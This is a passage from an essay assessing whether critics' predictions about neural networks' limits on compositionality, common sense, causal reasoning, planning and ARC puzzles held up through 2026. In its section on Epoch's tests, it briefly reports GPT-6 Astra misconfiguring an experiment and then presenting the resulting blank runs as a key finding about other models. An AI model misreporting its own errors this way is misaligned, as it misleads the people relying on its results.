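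The 2023 model got every item wrong on SCAN's length split. In New York University's announcement of the result, James Devitt reported that both the people and the small network outperformed ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the word-learning task. Those models are long out of date, and even an older one could do SCAN with the right help. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues (2022) showed an OpenAI code model 14 examples of breaking a command into simpler parts. It then solved at least 99% of every split, including length, against 16% with a more usual prompt. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a small program expanded the model's shorthand for repeated actions and SCAN had been public for years.

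Russin and colleagues suggest that a model trained on web text could acquire this ability because predicting text is itself a kind of meta-learning. The reason is presumably that documents keep introducing new names and terms and then using them, so a good predictor has to learn their meanings from context. If so, pretraining gives LLMs the kind of practice that Lake and Baroni arranged deliberately. That would also explain how a pretrained network can use a word like Marcus's "schmister" after one definition.

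### Languages that people cannot learn

In March 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made nearly the opposite complaint in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a *New York Times* essay that also dismissed the idea of such programs thinking morally. They wrote that these programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". On this view, human grammars have rules about phrases but never rules that count words, such as "put the verb's ending four words after the verb". A learner that learns both kinds of rule equally well cannot explain why human languages have only the first kind.

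Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, some on about 100 million words of English and others on versions of that text altered by shuffling words, reversing parts of sentences, or moving a verb marker. They measured how well each model predicted unseen text in the language it was trained on. Models learned ordinary English most efficiently and had the most trouble with randomly shuffled sentences. Languages that placed the verb marker by counting words were closer to English in difficulty, although models still did better when the marker came directly after the verb than when it came four words later.

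Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that neither rule in this last comparison is about phrases. Placing a marker directly after the verb depends on linear position too, so the experiment compared two positional rules, one with a longer distance. Random shuffling is also a very easy case, because it destroys information that any predictor would use.

Two studies from 2025 extended the method to other languages and got different results. Yang and colleagues' *Anything Goes?* trained GPT-2 models on 12 languages and found that the models could largely tell each real language from its impossible versions, but it found no clean separation between all the real languages and all the impossible ones. Ziv and colleagues' *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* used a wider set of alterations and found that GPT-2 learned most languages and their impossible versions equally easily.

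The essay's claim is too strong, because some impossible languages are harder for networks to learn. But networks do seem much less restricted in which languages they can learn than Chomsky believes children are. Their ability to learn impossible rules doesn't stop them from learning possible ones. These experiments used small models, so they provide little evidence about the systems of 2026.

### Symbolic structure that nobody built in

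All the tests so far measure what networks do. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, published in August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues looked inside networks for tensor products. Smolensky, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed these as a design decades earlier. They asked whether ordinary networks develop something like them when nobody builds them in.

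Their method, called DISCOVER, starts with a guess about the roles in an input. In a list of letters, each letter's role might be its position counted from both ends. The researchers then fit an equation, W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, so that its output is as close as possible to the network's internal vector. (W and b only stretch, rotate and shift the result.) Finally, they replace the network's vector with the equation's output and run the rest of the network. If the network still gives the right answer, the equation has captured what it was using.

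They began with small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave letters. In ten networks trained to reverse lists, the substitution worked at least 99.98% of the time. Across four architectures and three tasks, the lowest average was 97.3%. An equation that recorded which letters were present but not their order did badly, as expected. An equation that defined each letter's role by its neighbours, as Rumelhart and McClelland did in 1986, also did badly, even though it had 729 roles against 21, so the good fits don't come just from having many adjustable numbers.

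McCoy and colleagues found similar structure in the vectors that seven LLMs produce at the full stop after a sentence or list. They studied one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, more closely on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. Replacing its representations of the input with the equations lowered accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points.

The researchers could also edit part of a representation. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model answers −14. When they subtracted the equation's vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position", the model should have answered −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Another edit made the model treat "the economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones. Over 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. These edits are the best evidence in the paper because they show that the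 structure affects the model's answers and isn't just a convenient description of its vectors.

A network might still have a separate, unrelated code for every pairing of word and position, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn expected. To test this, the researchers fitted equations without certain pairings, such as C in third place, and used them to predict the missing ones. With three missing pairings, guessing would succeed one time in six. The equations' predictions were more accurate than guessing for almost every network, but exceptions included GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

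The paper acknowledges its limits. The experimenters had to guess the roles, and they chose tasks that a simple symbolic program could do perfectly. They described the representations without explaining how the networks compute them. A good fit also doesn't show which of several related coding schemes a network uses.

The most important caveat is that the researchers withheld the missing pairings from their equations but not from the networks' training. Networks may therefore systematically encode combinations they have seen and still fail on others, as in an earlier experiment where models that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may explain why compositional representations and poor compositional generalisation occur together.

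They interpret their results as support for a middle position, that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them. Using vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer, a decoder could reconstruct an entire complex sentence 71% of the time. When given the equation's tidier version of those vectors, it succeeded 96% of the time, even though it had been trained only on the originals. The symbolic pattern seems to be present but noisy. The critics were right that such structure is useful, but they were wrong that a designer has to build it in. How much this structure makes networks easier to inspect is a separate question.

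Griffiths and colleagues had reached a conclusion less favorable to symbols the year before. They argued that researchers can no longer cite productivity, compositionality and fast learning as proof that human minds run on symbols, because networks now show versions of all three. Symbols might still describe the problem that a mind solves, as aerodynamics describes what a wing must do, while something more like a neural network solves it. McCoy co-wrote both papers, and they are compatible. Griffiths and colleagues called for a better account of how networks might implement symbols in 2025, and the 2026 results provide part of one. Neither paper shows what happens in a brain. Both papers also acknowledge that the networks learned from language, code and mathematics that symbol users had produced, and it's unclear whether the structure would emerge without such data.

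### The amount of data

The critics' strongest surviving point is that networks need far more language than children do. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a child experiences 10 million to 100 million words, while LLMs train on trillions, at least 10,000 times as many. Models trained on child-sized amounts of text have a less impressive command of language, and neither they nor networks trained on video from head-mounted cameras yet have strong symbolic abilities.

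The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train the best model on at most 100 million words, has somewhat narrowed the gap between models and children. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, by Hu and colleagues, reports that the winning model in the 2024 round was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. No entry that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' baselines. Scores also rose strongly with computation, so some of the improvement came from processing the same words more, and it is not obvious that children learn this way.

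Networks may lack the necessary structure, and McCoy and colleagues allow that learning from as little data as humans get might require symbolic predispositions. Meta-learning can supply some of these. Griffiths and colleagues cite a network that, after such training, learned simple formal languages from a few examples. But the earlier training also used data. If we follow Zador and treat that training as the network's equivalent of evolution, it is unfair to compare it with one childhood. Nobody knows how much of the training data the comparison should therefore exclude.

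The gap matters less to engineers than to psychologists, because engineers have the trillions of words. It should matter most where little text exists, such as in a rarely written language.

| Claim | Kind | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks cannot have structured representations without implementing a symbol system (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) | Limit | Untestable as worded | Trained networks are approximately symbolic, and the two sides never agreed what counts as implementing |
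| Designers must build in symbolic rules for a network to generalise systematically (the engineering reading of the 1988 argument) | Limit | Failed | A standard transformer matched people in 2023 after suitable practice |
| Recurrent networks with ordinary training do not generalise systematically (Lake and Baroni, 2017) | Reliability | Held | 98.8% errors on "jump", with milder failures on later splits |
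| Separating grammar from meaning improves generalisation (2019) | Remedy | Held | It helped on SCAN, though training can also help without it |
| LLMs learn possible and impossible languages equally well (Chomsky and colleagues, 2023) | Limit | Held in a weaker form | Shuffled languages are harder, but many subtler alterations make little difference |
| Children need inborn mechanisms to acquire grammar (Chomsky, Pinker) | Limit, about people | Open | Models trained on a child's share of words still fall short, for reasons that remain unclear |
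| Deep learning is data hungry (Marcus, 2018) | Limit, "thus far" | Held | LLMs need trillions of words, though once trained they can learn a new word from a few examples |

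## Did reasoning, planning and common sense stay out of reach?

Turning "jump twice" into two jumps requires no knowledge of the world. The critics expected networks to do worse, and for longer, on problems that require knowledge of objects, people and causes. Several of their predictions are specific enough to check.

### Pronouns that need common sense

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell its history. Levesque named his questions Winograd schemas, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. The best-known schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one word:

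- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Readers see this at once because they know a thing won't fit in a container if the thing is too big or the container is too small. A program that always picks the nearer noun gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so that kind of trick scores 50%.

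Levesque also ruled out pairs that word association could solve. He rejected a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because it is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. He wrote in 2011 that with such pairs excluded, "having full access to a large corpus of English text might not help much".

He seemed to be right for several years. The best of six systems at the only competition, held in 2016, used a neural network and scored 58% on a related set of pronoun questions. Most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that a system reached 57.1% on Winograd schemas themselves in 2018. Kocijan's system reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team's reached 90.1% that November, compared with about 95%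 for people.

The successful systems started with a language model trained to predict words in a huge body of text, and that training helped them work out what a pronoun referred to. A program can replace the pronoun with each candidate, giving "because the trophy is too large" and "because the suitcase is too large", and choose the version to which the model assigns the higher probability. Further training on thousands of similar questions raised the scores.

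Kocijan's co-authors include Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who developed the test with Levesque, and also Marcus. They concede that machines have beaten it but deny that beating it takes common sense. They cite work by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who attributed the models' high scores to lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and answers that appeared in the training text. When Elazar's team corrected for these, the scores dropped significantly. Even when models chose the right noun, they often failed to pick the right explanation for it.

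Some of the clues are easy to find. One schema is about a man who has sold his house, bought a new one and will be "moving out of it" on Thursday. Google returned 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for the same phrase with "new" instead of "old". But only 37 of the 273 standard sentences had such obvious associations. A system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, so these clues alone can't explain a score of 90%. Leakage and subtler patterns might explain more.

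Others had warned the test's designers that programs might pass it without understanding, so it would be unfair to accuse the designers simply of changing their standard once programs met it. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter predicted in an email to Davis that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues say he was right. But if passing the test is weak evidence of understanding, then failing it in 2016 was weak evidence of a lack of understanding, so critics can't cite the early failures while dismissing the later successes.

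### The GPT-2 and GPT-3 error lists

Marcus and Davis also tested language models more simply, by starting a story and letting the model finish it. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), Marcus gave OpenAI's GPT-2 a story in which six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined. The model put the total at seventeen. That August, Marcus and Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, about GPT-2's much larger successor. In one story, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. In another, it had a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court.

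They concluded that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world". This claim about reliability was correct, since the model failed roughly half of their prompts. They had chosen difficult prompts, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary use, but the prompt about a teaspoon of juice described an everyday situation.

People disagreed about what the lists showed about future models. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander retried many of the prompts on newer models in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* and found that most of GPT-2's errors and some of GPT-3's had disappeared. Marcus and Davis objected that the published prompts could have leaked into training data, but leakage would not explain why later models also correctly answered many unpublished questions of the same kind.

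Alexander had also described Marcus as thinking that GPT's errors prove its whole approach is doomed. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228* records that Marcus replied that they were only "evidence", and that Alexander changed his text. Marcus put the chance of reaching human-level general AI without some form of symbol manipulation at 20%, while Alexander put it at 66%. Since Marcus's claim is one of probability, no single GPT error that is later fixed refutes it, though each one should count a little against it.

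In March 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus reviewed an article he had written two years earlier. He marked its claim that deep learning systems "frequently succumb to stupid errors" as "Still true". In November 2026, Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Anthropic's newest model still fell well behind people in some areas, but that its unevenness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, and he gives no error rate.

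### Causes and curves

Pearl's criticism was more mathematical. In 2018 he wrote that systems that work purely statistically "cannot reason about interventions and retrospection", and he told *Quanta Magazine* that deep learning's achievements amounted to "just fitting a curve to data". His argument depends on distinguishing three levels of question. Suppose a hospital keeps records on a drug that patients may choose to take.

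- Association: what share of the patients who took the drug recovered? This is P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among people with x.
- Intervention: what share would recover if doctors gave the drug to everyone? This is P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone sets x instead of just observing it.
- Counterfactual: one patient took the drug and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? This is P(y under x′ | x, y), where x′ is the choice she did not make.

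Records at one level may not be enough to answer questions at the next. Suppose that in each of two hospitals, half the patients take a drug, and 80% of them recover, compared with 20% of the others. In the first hospital, patients decide by tossing a coin, and the drug works. In the second, the drug does nothing, but all the patients with mild cases take it and none with severe cases do, and 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe cases recover regardless. The two hospitals have identical records, but giving everyone the drug would produce 80% recovery in the first and 50% in the second.

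A randomised trial would distinguish the two hospitals, but it may not answer the counterfactual question of whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Suppose half the patients given the drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may have no effect, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered if left alone. In the first case, every patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway, and in the second case none would have.

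In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022), Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the general result that, for almost all causal systems, data from one level do not determine the answers at a higher one. More data or a larger network cannot change this. But the same limit applies to a symbolic program or a human statistician with the same records and no further assumptions.

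With some assumptions, P(y | do(x)) can be calculated from the hospital's records. If the hospital also recorded severity, z, and severity is the only thing that affects both the choice of drug and recovery, then P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z)P(z), where the sum is over the degrees of severity. This requires that some patients at each degree took the drug and some didn't.

Unlike the hospital's records, an LLM's training text includes reports of randomised trials, repair manuals that say what happens when you replace a part, and arguments about what caused a war. Other people have already intervened, or at least reasoned about causes, and written down the result. Pearl acknowledged this in a 2023 interview with *Amstat News*, saying that the people who write such text already have causal models of the world. Curve fitting could never extract the fact that smoking causes cancer from a table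 of smokers and deaths, but a network can learn it by curve fitting on text that states it.

A system trained by imitation may also learn how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent only to imitate another agent's experiments. When the trained agent could act for itself, it used the same strategy to discover causal relationships that had never appeared in its training.

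Early tests of LLMs' causal reasoning gave mixed results. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-4 was right 97% of the time about which of two variables causes the other, and answered 92% of a set of counterfactual questions correctly. But many of the pairs, such as altitude and temperature, are familiar, and the models had memorised some of the data. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested 17 models on abstract variables instead, and the models performed close to chance. So the models of 2023 could state many causal facts but could not reliably infer causes from correlations. Pearl's theorem stands, but his statement was wrong if it meant that LLMs cannot answer questions about interventions at all.

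### Stacking blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his group argued more flatly in the 2024 paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that LLMs producing text one piece at a time "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification".

His group's usual test was Blocksworld, in which the planner must rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time and only if nothing is on top of it. The group also used a disguised version that replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up". The logic stayed the same, and a conventional planning program solves both versions equally well. A model that had merely absorbed descriptions of block stacking should do worse on the disguised version.

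| Date | System | Blocksworld | Disguised version | Outside search or checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | about 35% | under 5% | None |
| 2023–24 | GPT-4 with a plan checker | 82% | – | Yes, up to 15 rounds of corrections |
| Mid-2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | None |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | None supplied by the testers |

The last two rows come from Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati's *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). OpenAI had trained o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. This made it expensive to run, at about $42 per 100 problems, compared with under $2 for GPT-4. A conventional planner solved every problem in a fraction of a second. o1's success rate fell to 23.6% on problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. When a problem had no solution, o1 often produced a plan anyway.

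Kambhampati's group put o1 in a new category, the "large reasoning model", which would keep the claim about LLMs true. But o1 is still a language model that produces its reasoning as text, and the original claim made no exception for models trained further to do this. OpenAI did not disclose everything that happened inside o1, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a similar model, R1, which anyone can run without a separate search algorithm.

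A year later the gap had narrowed again. Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that GPT-5 solved about as many standard competition problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered the scores of all three LLMs tested, though less than it had for earlier models. Results in games suggest that progress continued in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

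The claim of a limit therefore failed within months. The group's remedy, an external checker, did help. It more than doubled GPT-4's score, though it turned out not to be necessary for this test.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing difficulty. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight discs need 255 and ten need 1,023. *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. As the puzzles neared that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Marcus asked in a headline whether this was a knockout blow for LLMs.

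Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen pointed out that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limit, and that models could write a correct short program to solve a 15-disc tower. Lawsen also noted that larger versions of another puzzle, a river crossing, had no solution, yet the test counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen later said that the reply was partly a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about the river crossing was correct.

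Accuracy can also collapse sharply without a sharp loss of ability. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of solving a puzzle with n discs perfectly is p to the power 2ⁿ − 1. At p = 0.999, that is 77% for eight discs, 36% for ten and practically zero for 15. This is still a failure of reliable execution, since a person who understood the puzzle could check each move, but it isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning.

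In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests and found evidence against both sides. When given only solvable cases, the models handled river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when the researchers let them answer in stages, so output limits explained only part of their difficulty.

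Elliot Meyerson and colleagues then got an LLM-based system to solve a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves, without an error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They had the model make one move per call and chose each move by a vote among several answers. They supplied the strategy, so the system did not work out the plan alone. The result supports a modest version of the critics' remedy, in which ordinary software around a network makes it more dependable.

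### Puzzles with a new rule every time

Chollet designed his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) so that memorised knowledge would be of little use. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, built from core knowledge such as movement and counting.

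In 2019 Chollet wrote that ARC "does not appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique". The word "existing" limits this claim to the methods of the time. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 did very well on it, he made the more interesting claim that simply scaling up what developers had done from 2019 to 2023 "is not enough".

His organisation, now the ARC Prize Foundation, has made the test harder twice. ARC-AGI-2 removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and its puzzles often combine several rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the third version, a set of small games without instructions. The player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

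| Date | System | Version | Score | Cost | Outside search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner, no neural network | 1 | about 20% | – | Yes, through combinations of hand-written operations |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 1 | 0% | – | No |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 | 5% | – | No |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview version | 1 | 75.7% | about $20 a puzzle | Not disclosed |
| December 2024 | The same, with 172 times the computation | 1 | 87.5% | thousands of dollars a puzzle | Not disclosed |
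| November 2025 | Contest winner | 2 | 24.03% | about $0.20 a puzzle | No, but further training on each puzzle's examples |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2 | 54.2% | about $16 a puzzle | None supplied by the testers |
| March 2026 | Best models at launch | 3 | under 1% | – | No |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its own notes | 3 | 62.7% | $26,098 in all | No |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning between moves | 3 | 99.9% | $18,817 in all | No |

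The first rows support Chollet. Companies spent vastly more on training between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, and scores rose by five points. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in early 2025 without training it to reason at length, scored about 10% on the original ARC. Scores rose quickly when models began to reason at length before answering. Nobody has tested whether an enormous model of the older kind would have succeeded, because developers had found a cheaper method.

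By late 2026, ARC was no longer much of an obstacle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on hidden puzzles. Competitors had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a rival entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Its system uses several copies of an open LLM to write and test programs that might transform the grids, and another stage revises the answers. This is a kind of search that runs outside the network but is guided by it.

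On ARC-AGI-3, the software around a model made a surprisingly large difference to its score. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when it could carry its reasoning from one move to the next and 70.3% when it could keep only notes. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest notes-only score, at 81.2%. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show a similar gap. With only notes, more reasoning effort raised its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. When it kept its reasoning, more effort made almost no difference because it already scored above 98%. Much of its trouble was apparently with remembering what it had worked out.

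These games also bear on Pearl's second level, intervention, because a player has to press a button to learn what it does. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of game levels. It did so by recording each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for years, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), though he added that nobody knew how robust the ability was. He has a point that symbols are useful, but the model wrote these rules itself, whereas Chollet had recommended in 2019 that designers hard-code core knowledge.

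Hand-built knowledge still has one clear advantage, which is its low cost. Case and Danger's solver, AlexNot, has no neural network and uses pattern-matchers based on core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 31.53%. Both scores were far below the best by the end of 2026. Case and Danger argue for their approach on cost and readability, and they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

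### What was still weak in late 2026

Most office work, unlike a puzzle, has no right answer that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on 11 tasks from its staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to employees. Every output would have needed revision or rejection.

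Marcus and Davis would have recognized some of the errors. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human researcher might also set the limit too low, but would probably wonder why so many answers were blank. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic despite being shown many examples of Epoch's style.

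*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself would not have caught the problem. Still, the best score had risen by 17 points in a few weeks, and in October Epoch had already dropped one charting task because a model could do it.

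*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes "a growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. Agents can now do much of the engineering in a research project, but when Kapoor's group had them produce whole papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected them. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are easy to verify, since a computer can check every step.

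In September 2026 Marcus expected GPT-6 Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Epoch's results fit this, though by then it was not a very difficult prediction. The gap between the two kinds of task does not clearly support his explanation that networks need extra structure, because a shortage of training feedback would produce the same gap without any such need. Developers can automatically reward a model millions of times for a correct proof or a working program, but they have no comparable way to reward good judgement about which finding matters. If feedback is the cause, the gap should shrink as developers find ways to grade open-ended work, and it should shrink much less if networks lack something more basic. Nobody has yet run a test that separates these explanations. The ARC Prize Foundation plans a fourth version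 of its test for early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas.

| Claim | Kind | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large body of text "might not help much" with Winograd schemas (Levesque, 2011) | Limit, hedged | Failed | Models trained on such text passed 90% in 2019 |
| GPT-3 is "not a reliable interpreter of the world" (Marcus and Davis, 2020) | Reliability | Held | It failed about half of their everyday scenarios |
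| Larger models will keep making errors of common sense (a common reading of the GPT lists) | Reliability | Held in a weaker form | Most of the simple errors went, but poor judgement in open-ended work remains |
| Purely statistical systems cannot answer questions about interventions (Pearl, 2018) | Limit | Held | Mathematicians have proved it for passive data without causal assumptions |
| The same claim, applied to LLMs | Limit | Failed | Their training text reports experiments, and they can run their own |
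| LLMs cannot plan by themselves (Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024) | Limit | Failed | o1-preview solved 97.8% of Blocksworld problems that September |
| An external checker will improve LLMs' plans (same paper) | Remedy | Held | GPT-4 rose from about 35% to 82% |
| Reasoning models collapse on larger puzzles (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) | Reliability | Held in a weaker form | One puzzle was unsolvable, but errors on long towers were real |
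| No machine learning method of 2019 could approach ARC (Chollet, 2019) | Limit, "existing" | Held | GPT-3 scored 0% |
| Scaling the methods of 2019 to 2023 "is not enough" for ARC (Chollet, 2024) | Limit | Held | Large gains came only with reasoning at length before answering |
| Designers should hard-code core knowledge (Chollet, 2019), read as a requirement for solving ARC | Remedy | Failed | General LLMs solved it without hand-coded core knowledge |
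| GPT-6 Astra will struggle with open-ended tasks (Marcus, 2026) | Reliability | Held | It and its successor each met 65% of Epoch's standards |

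## Who gets the credit when a network uses a proof checker or runs code?

The critics mainly proposed combining networks with symbols, and by 2026 the leading AI systems did so in some way. They ran Python programs, called search tools and wrote proofs for other software to check. In a 27 May post, Marcus (2026) called this trend "absolute vindication" of his 30-year argument that neurosymbolic tools had to be part of the solution.

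His opponents reply that he has replaced a strong claim with a weak one, since a network that calls a calculator is still a network. Connectionists had also expected something like this. In 1986 Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people do long multiplication by writing digits on paper and reacting to what they see. On this account, the brain only needs to recognise patterns because the symbols are on the paper.

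Both camps can claim the same machine because they have never agreed on what counts as symbolic. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, defines a symbol as any indivisible unit that is distinct from other units. By that definition, even the nodes of a simple network are symbols. He says openly that this lets believers in symbol systems co-opt the successes of neural networks, but it also means that no network's success could count against their view. Belle and Marcus (2026) make the advocates' best recent case in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, where they count code interpreters as neurosymbolic. In a footnote they "gloss over" whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver, though much of the dispute depends on the answer.

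Tree search is also hard to credit to one side. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that systems built on human insight keep losing to systems that apply more computation to search and learning. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that some researchers think he overstated this, and gives the example of Stockfish, the best chess program, which pairs a network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. Sutton could cite the same tree as an example of search.

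### Four places to put the symbols

It helps to ask where the symbols are in a given system, because each arrangement bears on different predictions.

| Where the symbols are | Example | What success supports | What success counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in by designers | A fixed logic engine that every answer passes through | The remedy claim, if a similar system without the engine does worse | The view that hand-built parts only get in the way |
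| Learned inside the network | The approximate tensor products that McCoy and colleagues found in LLMs | The claim that reasoning benefits from structured representations | The claim that designers have to supply them |
| A checker during training | Software that rewards a network for each valid proof | The claim that imitating human text is not enough | The claim that the finished network needs symbolic machinery, if it works without the checker |
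| A tool in use | A chatbot that writes and runs a Python program | The claim that networks with tools are more dependable than networks alone | The claim that networks cannot learn to handle formal symbols |

The first arrangement best fits Marcus's 2018 division of labour, in which networks handle perception and symbols handle inference and abstraction. The fourth fits it only partly, because the network has to decide what to compute, write a correct program and interpret the result, all of which require some inference. The third uses symbolic knowledge before the network works on any real problem, but this is not what nativists meant by innate structure.

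Many systems use more than one arrangement. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out that developers of frontier models already use solvers and proof checkers in training and deployment. The researchers treat this as common ground and ask where else such methods could help, which seems more useful than arguing over who predicted it.

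### Olympiad problems with and without a checker

Belle and Marcus's strongest examples are two systems that Google DeepMind announced in 2024. One of them, AlphaGeometry, solves geometry problems with a symbolic engine that deduces everything it can from a diagram. When the engine can deduce nothing more, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. The engine also generated the language model's training examples. On 30 olympiad problems, DeepMind found that the engine alone solved 14, the engine with the language model solved 25, and GPT-4 alone solved none. Both parts clearly contributed, so the result is good evidence for built-in structure.

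AlphaProof uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. A network proposes steps, Lean accepts or rejects them, and training rewards the network for proofs that Lean accepts. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal standard. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours in total.

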